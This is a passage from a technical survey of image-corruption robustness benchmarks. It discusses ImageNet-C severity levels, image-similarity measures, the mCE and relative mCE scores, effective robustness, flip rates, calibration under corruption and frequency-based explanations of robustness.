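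$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The next table gives the average PSNR at each severity. A lower PSNR means more damage, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

| Corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Glass blur | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Snow | 15.3 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
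| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| JPEG | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Elastic transform | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

At severity 3, JPEG and frost differ by 17 decibels, a factor of about 50 in squared error. JPEG at severity 5 does less damage on this measure than Gaussian noise at severity 1. Glass blur becomes slightly milder at severities 2 and 4, where the number of shuffling passes drops, and snow barely changes between severities 2 and 3. Elastic transform does the most damage at severity 2.

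PSNR compares pixels at the same position, so it heavily penalises a tilted picture that a person would recognise at once. The elastic figures may therefore exaggerate how hard the two lowest levels are. A second measure, LPIPS, compares how a trained neural network represents the two images. Elastic transform also peaks at severity 2 on LPIPS, but glass blur and frost get worse at every level. Zoom blur becomes slightly milder at severities 3 and 5, where the code widens the gaps between the enlarged copies it averages.

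The taxonomy uses these measures to describe damage, not to predict how many mistakes a model will make. It also compares severity levels across suites. Both ImageNet-C-style suites and research on perceived image quality grade "Gaussian blur" from 1 to 5, but the strengths differ. A level 3 corruption can be barely measurable in one suite and severe in another. In tests with an object detector, ImageNet-C-style corruptions generally caused larger losses than the image-quality distortions at the same level. Level numbers are therefore not comparable between suites, and even within ImageNet-C they are only a rough guide.

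### Accuracy at each level

Averaged over corruptions, accuracy falls with each increase in severity. *PRIME* (2021), which introduces a data augmentation method, also tests an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. The model's accuracy is 95.0% on clean images and 87.4%, 81.7%, 75.7%, 68.3% and 56.7% at severities 1 to 5. It drops 6 to 7 points from each severity level to the next, except between levels 4 and 5, where it drops nearly 12.

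An average over 15 corruptions can decline smoothly even if some of them don't, so these figures don't settle whether each list is in order of difficulty. Individual corruptions can depart from the average in other benchmarks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 42 corruptions at three strengths of its own. On both of its question sets, glass blur did the most harm at its lowest strength and the least at its highest. On one of these sets, glass blur at its lowest strength lowered the average accuracy of nine models by 8.1 percentage points, while a reduction in brightness at its highest strength lowered it by only 1.6.

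Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. That is fair for comparisons between corruptions, but strength still matters overall. Low-strength corruptions removed an average of 1.6% of the benefit of seeing the image, while high-strength corruptions removed 9.7% on the same questions.

They also count a violation whenever a stronger setting does less harm than a weaker one, however small the difference. They fixed the random draws and argue that the violations therefore reflect real model behaviour. But a sample of 869 questions still leaves an uncertainty of about 1 percentage point for a single accuracy near 90%, so small reversals in one model could be chance. The glass blur result is harder to dismiss as chance because it appears in the nine-model average on two sets of questions. It might still come partly from the chosen settings, since glass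 blur combines several settings.

### Matching by image similarity

Designers of later suites have tried to give severity levels a more definite meaning. One option is to match levels by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that compares two images one small window at a time. It checks whether corresponding windows have similar average brightness, similar contrast, and the same pattern of light and dark. For windows x and y,

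$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

where μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance, and σ with the subscript xy the covariance, which measures how far the two windows vary together. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

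Suppose a corruption reduces the contrast in a window to 0.4 of its original value without changing the mean. Ignoring the constants, the SSIM is 0.8/1.16, or about 0.69. Adding independent noise with the same variance as the window instead gives an SSIM of 2/3, or about 0.67. The two corruptions therefore have nearly the same SSIM, but one may lower a classifier's accuracy much more than the other.

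3D Common Corruptions (3DCC), a suite that uses scene depth and geometry, applies SSIM matching at each severity level. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* reports that the new corruptions initially differed in intensity from ImageNet-C's. For a corruption with a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, the designers adjusted the new version at each severity until its average SSIM over all the images equalled that of the old version. For corruptions without a counterpart, they increased the strength over five levels while keeping SSIM in a similar range to the others. They excluded changes of viewpoint and object occlusion from SSIM matching because these alter the scene itself, and varied them smoothly instead.

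This keeps average image similarity the same for the old and new motion blur, so a difference in a model's accuracy between them is less likely to come from one blur being stronger. Individual images can still differ in similarity, and one blur can still be harder for a model than the other. The procedure also carries over any unevenness in the original levels, so matching the two motion blurs at severity 3 doesn't make that level comparable to severity 3 of fog.

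The choice of measure can reverse the order of two corruptions. In the taxonomy's measurements, the strongest Gaussian noise lowers SSIM by only 0.067, while the mildest fog lowers it by 0.163. On LPIPS the noise is far worse, at 0.664 compared with 0.206 for the fog. The SSIM figure for noise is surprisingly low, since by the formula above such strong noise should destroy most of the similarity within a small window. The calculation may have used unusual settings.

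### Matching by a model's errors

Another way to set severity is to adjust each corruption until a chosen baseline model reaches a target error rate. ImageNet-C-bar uses this method to match ImageNet-C's difficulty. LAION-C uses it to push accuracy towards chance at its strongest level, and some tests of adaptation use it to calibrate streams of corruptions.

Error matching makes corruptions at the same severity level equally hard for the baseline model. Difficulty is closer than pixel similarity to what a robustness benchmark measures, but the amount of visible damage can vary between corruptions. If the baseline is unusually sensitive to noise, faint noise will produce the target error, while blur must be heavy to do so. A newer model that handles noise well will then make few errors on the noise test, and the levels will no longer be equally hard for that model.

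ImageNet-C applies a related correction after the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so they divide a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption. They add up the errors over all five severity levels before dividing, so the correction adjusts for differences between corruptions but doesn't make their individual levels equivalent.

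### Matching by human perception

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base the range of a test on what people can still recognise. Their principle is that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect a machine's either.

Hu and colleagues score the visible change in an image from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus the image's Visual Information Fidelity, an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. They use this score because the same setting can affect two photographs very differently. For example, brightening may reveal an object in a dark photograph but hide one in a pale photograph.

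Hu and colleagues then showed ImageNet photographs to people recruited online. About 2,000 people took part across this experiment and a second one on CIFAR-10. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". The ImageNet experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each of eight kinds of change, and five people judged every image. The researchers sorted the pairs by how visibly the image had changed and used a statistical test to find where human accuracy dropped below its level on the originals.

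People tolerated a visible change of up to 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for colour jitter (random changes to the colours). These limits are evidence against relying on image similarity alone, because they would be about the same for every change if equal scores meant equal difficulty for people.

The limits were lower on CIFAR-10 (0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression) than on ImageNet (0.84 and 0.94). This supports using gentler settings on small images, at least for these two corruptions.

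This approach requires that people can still do the task, but lets the physical damage and the difficulty for a model vary. It also gives a reason to stop at a particular strength, which ImageNet-C's lists lack. Hu and colleagues draw random settings instead of using five fixed levels, and keep the images within the tolerated range.

The limits apply only to the task, the images and the type of change in the experiment. Telling a car from everything else is much easier than telling 120 breeds of dog apart, so people would probably reach their limit sooner on the full ImageNet task. The limits also depend on the number of responses, because more would let the statistical test detect smaller drops in accuracy. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. When Hu and colleagues looked at whether people kept the same answer, instead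 of accuracy, the limit for contrast fell from 0.77 to 0.28.

### Keeping or dropping severity 5

At severity 5, some images may no longer contain enough information to identify the object, which is a reason to leave that level out. Yet some work on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model using unlabelled test images, reports results only at severity 5. For example, *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the highest level of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

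The choice of severity levels makes a large difference to the reported accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRIME* averages 78.3% over severities 1 to 4, 74.0% over all five levels, and 56.7% at severity 5 alone. The choice can also change the gap between methods. On ImageNet-C, PRIME's advantage over DeepAugment, an earlier augmentation method, is 3.4 points at severity 4 and 5.5 at severity 5, so reporting only severity 5 would favour PRIME.

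The choice of severity levels can even determine whether a method appears to help or hurt. Suppose an adaptation method gains 6 points at severity 5 but loses 1 point at each of the other four levels. Averaged over all five levels, it gains 0.4 points, but without severity 5 it loses 1 point. A user whose camera mostly produces mild corruption would be better off without it.

Severity 5 leaves the most room for improvement, so it is a sensible stress test for adaptation. However, some errors at this level may be unavoidable for any model. Excluding severity 5 reduces that problem, but it also removes the conditions in which models differ most and in which a safety-critical system may be most likely to fail.

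A single cutoff is crude because severity 5 isn't the same amount of damage for every corruption. It discards severity 5 JPEG images that people may still recognise easily, but keeps severity 4 snow images, which have a much lower PSNR. Researchers could use human tests to set a separate limit for each corruption. They would also need separate limits for each dataset, because the severity 5 Gaussian noise that Nam and colleagues used on CIFAR images would fall between severities 1 and 2 on the ImageNet-C scale.

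## How the scores are computed

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich reduce them to a single number in two steps. First they compute a Corruption Error (CE) for each corruption c, by dividing the classifier's errors by AlexNet's:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

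E is the top-1 error of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. Both CE and mCE are percentages, and lower is better.

ResNet-50 is the example in the table. The first two columns of numbers are published, and multiplying them gives ResNet-50's approximate error on each corruption. On Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 88.6%, so a CE of 80 means that ResNet-50's error is about 71%. The last column gives ResNet-50's relative CE, a second published score defined below.

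| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 | 101 |
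| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 | 89 |
| Elastic transform | 64.6 | 85 | 55 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 47 | 132 |

The 15 CEs in the table average 76.9, while the published mCE is 76.7. The difference comes from rounding, since each entry can be off by up to half a point.

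ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but it gets about 61% of the images wrong on average, which agrees with the 39.2% accuracy that Schneider and colleagues report. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020), a paper on a training method, reports both numbers. One of its ResNet-50 models has an mCE of 77.7 and an average error of 61.5%.

### How AlexNet sets the weights

The mCE weights every CE equally, so an extra error raises it more on corruptions where AlexNet's error is lower. If AlexNet's average error on a corruption is A, one extra percentage point of error on that corruption raises the mCE by 1/(15A) points. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), a paper on adapting models to new data, lists AlexNet's error as 0.564592 on brightness and 0.922640 on impulse noise. One extra point of error adds 0.118 to the mCE on brightness and 0.072 on impulse noise.

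Corruptions that AlexNet handled well count for more in the score. Brightness, JPEG and elastic transform together make up about 26% of the total weight, and the three kinds of noise make up about 17%. Each group would make up 20% in a plain average.

This weighting can change which of two models scores better. The next table shows this with invented numbers for a benchmark with only two corruptions, on which AlexNet's error is 90% for noise and 50% for brightness.

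| Invented model | Noise error (%) | Brightness error (%) | Average error (%) | Noise CE | Brightness CE | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40 | 42.5 | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| B | 63 | 25 | 44.0 | 70 | 50 | 60 |

Model A makes fewer mistakes overall, but model B has the better mCE. A user who expects equal amounts of noise and brightness, and considers all mistakes equally bad, should choose A.

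The choice of baseline affects the ranking, although Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do in place of AlexNet. A baseline that was always wrong would turn the mCE into the plain average error. AlexNet seems to be unusually good at JPEG images, so later networks look worse on them by comparison. For example, SqueezeNet, a small network with slightly better clean accuracy than AlexNet, has a CE of 134 on JPEG but between 97 and 109 on every other corruption.

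The denominator can also differ between papers. Fischer and Alemi, who note that teams have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, take their AlexNet errors from an earlier paper. For CIFAR-10-C they divide by a different baseline model's errors, so their mCE of 52.0 isn't on the same scale as an ImageNet-C score. A similar problem arises if a team corrupts images in memory but divides by AlexNet's errors on the official JPEG files.

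### Relative mCE and the results of 2019

A classifier can improve its mCE simply by getting better at all images, clean ones included. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score that counts only the rise in error above the clean error:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

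The relative mCE is the average of the relative CE over the 15 corruptions. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to about 71%, or 47 points, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%, or 45 points. The ratio of these increases, as a percentage, gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of 104, even though it makes far fewer mistakes on noisy images than AlexNet.

This score produced the best-known finding of the 2019 paper. From AlexNet in 2012 to ResNet-50 in 2015, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Clean error fell by 19.6 points and average error on corrupted images by about 18, so most of the improvement on corrupted images came with the improvement on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed.

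"Barely changed" is more accurate than "declined", the word in one of the paper's captions. Relative CE depends even more than CE on AlexNet's particular results, because it divides by the rise in AlexNet's error, which is sometimes small. That rise is only 13 points on brightness, compared with 49 on impulse noise, so one extra point of error on brightness counts almost four times as much as one on impulse noise. Without elastic transform and JPEG, ResNet-50's relative mCE would be 99.8.

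The conclusion also depends on measuring the decline by subtraction. An accurate network has more accuracy to lose, and a network that guesses at random would have a nearly perfect relative mCE because it has almost no accuracy to lose. Robustness improved considerably if it is measured as the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps on corrupted images. AlexNet keeps about 21 of its 56.5 points, or 37%, and ResNet-50 keeps about 39 of its 76.1 points, or 51%.

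The same paper contains evidence that some designs, including DenseNet and ResNeXt, improved robustness even on the stricter score. DenseNet passes the output of each layer to many later layers, and ResNeXt splits the work of each layer among parallel paths.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
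| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found the same pattern in a separate test with 38 corruption types, where average accuracy was 43.5% for DenseNet-121 and 41.6% for ResNet-50. The finding that robustness did not improve therefore applies only to the line of networks from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

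The larger DenseNet and ResNeXt also beat their smaller versions on both scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested whether simpler models might be more robust, using CondenseNet, a network reduced in size for mobile devices. It had an mCE of 80.8 and a clean error of 26.3%, and reducing it further made both figures worse.

### Effective and relative robustness

Relative mCE compares every network's loss of accuracy with AlexNet's. A fairer comparison would be with other networks of the same clean accuracy, and *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* introduced a measure for this called effective robustness:

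$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test images, acc₂ is accuracy under the shift, and β gives the typical shifted accuracy for a network with that standard accuracy. A network whose shifted accuracy matches this typical value has an effective robustness of 0.

To find β, the researchers took 78 networks trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, with no special robustness training. They converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), fitted a straight line to the converted values, and converted the line back into accuracies. A gain of five percentage points is larger on the logit scale near the top, measuring 0.75 from 90% to 95% but only 0.20 from 50% to 55%. The scale also keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. The researchers chose it because it gave the best straight-line fits.

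Two networks are enough for a rough estimate of effective robustness. In the 38-corruption test, AlexNet has 56.5% clean accuracy and 21.6% average accuracy on corrupted images, while ResNet-50 has 76.1% and 41.6%. A straight line through these two points on the logit scale predicts 39.3% accuracy on corrupted images for DenseNet-121, which has 74.4% clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 reaches 43.5%, so its effective robustness is about 4 points. A fit to all 78 networks would give a somewhat different figure.

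High effective robustness alone doesn't make a training method useful, because the method may lower accuracy on both clean and shifted images. The second measure, relative robustness, is the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

where f is the original network and f′ is the network after the intervention. One ResNet-50 in the study, trained with defocus blur, shows why both measures are necessary. Its clean accuracy is only 31.9%, and its average accuracy on corrupted images is 18.2%. The rough line predicts about 8.5% at that clean accuracy (a long way below the two networks that define the line), which makes the effective robustness roughly +10 points. But the matching network without this training reaches 42.1% on corrupted images, so the relative robustness is −24 points. Nobody should prefer the blur-trained network.

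The study gives an example of two models whose ranking depends on the measure used. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and the second's from 90% to 76%, so the second is more accurate under the shift but has the larger drop.

| Measure | First model | Second model | More robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under shift | 75% | 76% | Second |
| Loss of accuracy | 5 points | 14 points | First |
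| Effective robustness | 75 − β(80) | 76 − β(90) | First, if β rises by more than 1 point between 80% and 90% |

CE matches the first row of the table because it depends only on errors under corruption, and relative CE matches the second row. Effective robustness is higher for the first model on any realistic trend, since a network that gains 10 points on clean images normally gains more than 1 point on shifted ones. Relative robustness applies only when one model is a modified version of the other. If the first model had been made by modifying the second, its relative robustness would be −1 point. The second model is still the better choice for a user who only wants the most correct answers under the shift.

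The trend's value as a reference also depends on the networks used to fit it. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that clean ImageNet accuracy is a misleading basis for comparing a network trained on ImageNet with one trained on web images. The web-trained network may have modest ImageNet accuracy because it wasn't trained on ImageNet, which makes its accuracy on other test sets look surprisingly high. When they controlled for accuracy on several test sets that covered all the models' training data, the apparent advantage of web-trained networks shrank.

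### Flip rates on ImageNet-P

ImageNet-P tests stability instead of correctness, so it needs a different score. It applies ten kinds of change to each validation image: two kinds of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sliding, rotation, tilting and rescaling. Each sequence has more than 30 frames. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the top prediction changes:

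$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

Here k₁ is the number of times the top prediction changes during the first sequence, k₂ the number during the second, and so on. Noise doesn't build up from frame to frame, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each noisy frame with the clean image rather than with the previous frame for the two noise types.

ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6% under gradual rescaling, which means its prediction changes between four and five times, on average, in a sequence of 31 frames. AlexNet's flip probability is 23.5%. Dividing ResNet-18's figure by AlexNet's gives a flip rate of 66%, and averaging the flip rates for all ten types of image change gives the mean flip rate (mFR).

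The mFR fell much further than the mCE, to 58.0 for ResNet-50 and 43.2 for ResNeXt-101. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found no natural way to define a relative version, so the score doesn't separate stability from general accuracy. It also has the same weighting problem as the mCE. AlexNet's flip probability is 4.9% for brightness and 30.1% for shot noise, so a flip under brightness counts about six times as much as one under shot noise. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a perfect mFR of 0.

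A stricter companion score measures changes in the order of the five most likely labels. ResNet-50 scores 78.3, again with AlexNet set at 100, so its improvement in stability over AlexNet is smaller for the top five labels than for the top label alone.

*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) reports that even in large modern models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, shifting an image by one pixel can significantly change its internal representation for about 40% of test images. A representation can change without changing the predicted label, so this figure is not a flip rate. The paper's own method reduced the figure to under 5% and lowered classification accuracy by about 1%.

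### The worst corruption

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 averages over corruptions on which its error varies widely, from about 32% on brightness to 77% on impulse noise. Impulse noise has the highest error, but glass blur has the highest CE, at 89, because CE divides a model's error by AlexNet's, and AlexNet does especially badly on impulse noise.

If a camera often produces one kind of corruption, the error on that corruption matters more than any average. Two networks with the same mCE can also have very different worst cases. Publishing all 15 errors, preferably at each severity, gives readers this information and requires no extra computation.

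### Confidence under corruption

None of the scores so far uses a classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. Confidence matters when a system has to decide whether to act on a prediction or pass the image to a person. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin B:

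$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{B}\frac{|B|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B)-\mathrm{conf}(B)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 60 of 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and makes the other 40 with 50% confidence and gets 45% of them right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. One that ignored the image and gave each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories a probability of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated.

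Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the ECE of ResNet-50 models under 16 of the ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as severity increased. They also tested several remedies. Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a constant, chosen on clean images, before converting them to probabilities. Dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. Their ensemble averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

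| Method | ECE, 25th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The percentiles cover the 80 corrupted versions of the test set. Temperature scaling helps under mild corruption but much less under severe corruption, where the temperature chosen on clean images no longer fits. The ensemble is the only method that stays fairly well calibrated throughout. Size alone doesn't seem to explain its advantage, because on CIFAR-10 doubling the filters in a single network brought no comparable gain, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

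*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration still worsens with corruption, but more slowly in newer designs such as the Vision Transformer. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found networks whose ECE falls as severity rises. ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three recent designs with extensive pretraining, are underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt has a clean accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for a less accurate Vision Transformer.

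ECE falls partly because two errors cancel out. Corruption usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which worsens calibration in an overconfident network but improves it in an underconfident one. If accuracy starts at 86% and confidence at 77%, a corruption that takes 20 points off accuracy and 11 off confidence leaves both at 66%. These networks also have a real advantage, since Hekler and colleagues found that their confidence drifted less relative to accuracy than it did in older networks.

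This cancelling also explains how recalibration can increase calibration error on corrupted images. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5, compared with leaving the network unscaled. Once the initial underconfidence is corrected, it can no longer offset the later drift toward overconfidence.

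A classifier's confidence falls when images are visibly corrupted, but by less than its accuracy. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to sort images into 25 broad categories. At corruption strengths that lowered accuracy by about 30 points, average confidence fell by 18.6 points. When accuracy fell by the same amount because the images showed unfamiliar subtypes, such as new breeds of dog, confidence fell by only 10.8 points. A network's confidence under corruption may therefore overstate how well it handles less visible kinds of shift.

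The better calibration of recent networks under corruption may not carry over to specialised images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, the ECE rose with the error rate, as it does in older networks. They attribute the better calibration seen earlier to training on vast amounts of similar data, not to the networks' design. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 models on satellite images and found that the ECE rose steeply with corruption severity. As severity increased, the models' calibration ranking on clean images predicted their ranking on corrupted ones less and less well.

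Researchers are still looking for corrections that work under such shifts. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and gradually replaces its prediction with a cautious default as an image's internal representation moves away from the training data. It learns how quickly to do this from ordinary validation images alone, and the paper reports better calibration under shift. The method still depends on a distance measure that rises when the network is likely to be wrong.

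## Which corruptions test the same weakness

Each of the 15 corruptions counts equally in the mCE, but a network that is robust to Gaussian noise is usually robust to shot noise too, so those two come close to being one test with double weight. Researchers have looked for such duplicates by comparing how corruptions change an image's spatial frequencies, and by training networks on one corruption and testing them on another.

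### Fine detail and broad gradients

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, stripes of light and dark that differ in spacing, angle and strength. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of its stripes that fit across the image. A gradually darkening sky consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur and grass contain many high ones. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. In natural photographs, most of the strength is at low frequencies.

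To find a corruption's spectrum, researchers subtract the clean image X from the corrupted image C(X), take the Fourier transform of the difference, and average the result over many images. Some spectra follow from the corruption's formula. The contrast corruption changes each pixel value by (c − 1)(x − μ), which gives a faint negative of the photograph, so its spectrum is concentrated at low frequencies like the photograph's. Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong at every frequency. It counts as a high-frequency corruption only because photographs are much weaker at high frequencies than at low ones. Blur barely changes broad gradients, so the difference between the blurred and clean images is mostly lost fine detail.

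Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, reduce the spectrum to one number, the share of the change that lies at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

H is a filter that removes low frequencies. If the squared size of the change is 10 before filtering and 8 after, the high-frequency share is 0.8.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, sorted all 15 corruptions by the look of their spectra on CIFAR-10-C.

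| Frequency group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| High | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, pixelation, JPEG |
| Middle | Defocus blur, glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur, elastic transform |
| Low | Brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow |

The noise, blur and weather families each stay together, but the digital family splits three ways. The boundaries between groups are not sharp. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) puts pixelation in the middle group, while *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) calls it an outlier. *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* (2020) classifies blur as a low-frequency corruption because low frequencies are what remain in a blurred image. That definition is based on what the corruption leaves in the image rather than what it changes.

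*Neural Image Compression* (Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses the label "high" for corruptions with substantial high-frequency content, so a corruption with that label may also change other frequencies.

### Why noise training can hurt on fog

Ford and colleagues had found that training on Gaussian noise, or on adversarial examples, can lower accuracy on fog and contrast even as it helps on noise. To explain this, Yin and colleagues measured each network's sensitivity to individual frequencies with a Fourier heat map, made as follows:

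1. Take a wave pattern with a single frequency and angle, and scale it to a fixed strength.
2. Add it to the test images, flipping its sign at random and treating each colour channel separately.
3. Measure the network's error rate on these images, and plot it as one point on a map with the lowest frequencies at the centre.
4. Repeat for every other wave.

On ImageNet, the waves typically change each colour value by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of them cut accuracy to below 30%. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the low frequencies near the centre of the map.

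The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C are consistent with this. The last column is for a network with a low-pass filter in front of it, which removes fine detail from every training and test image. All figures are percentages, averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
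| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the features the networks learn to use. A network given only high frequencies, which carry fine detail, can still classify 50% of ImageNet correctly, even though the images look almost blank to people. Noise obscures this detail, so a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and relies more on broad gradients, which fog and low contrast damage.

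The low-pass network is the best evidence for this explanation, because it is more accurate on noise and less accurate on fog even though it was not trained on noise. On ImageNet, a high-pass filter, which removes broad gradients, had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowering it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%.

Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average spectrum as the fog corruption. Its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, and at the highest it dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. If frequency were all that mattered, accuracy should have improved. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, since most of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies. Another likely reason is that the fog function also compresses contrast,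 which added noise doesn't imitate.

### How far the frequency account holds

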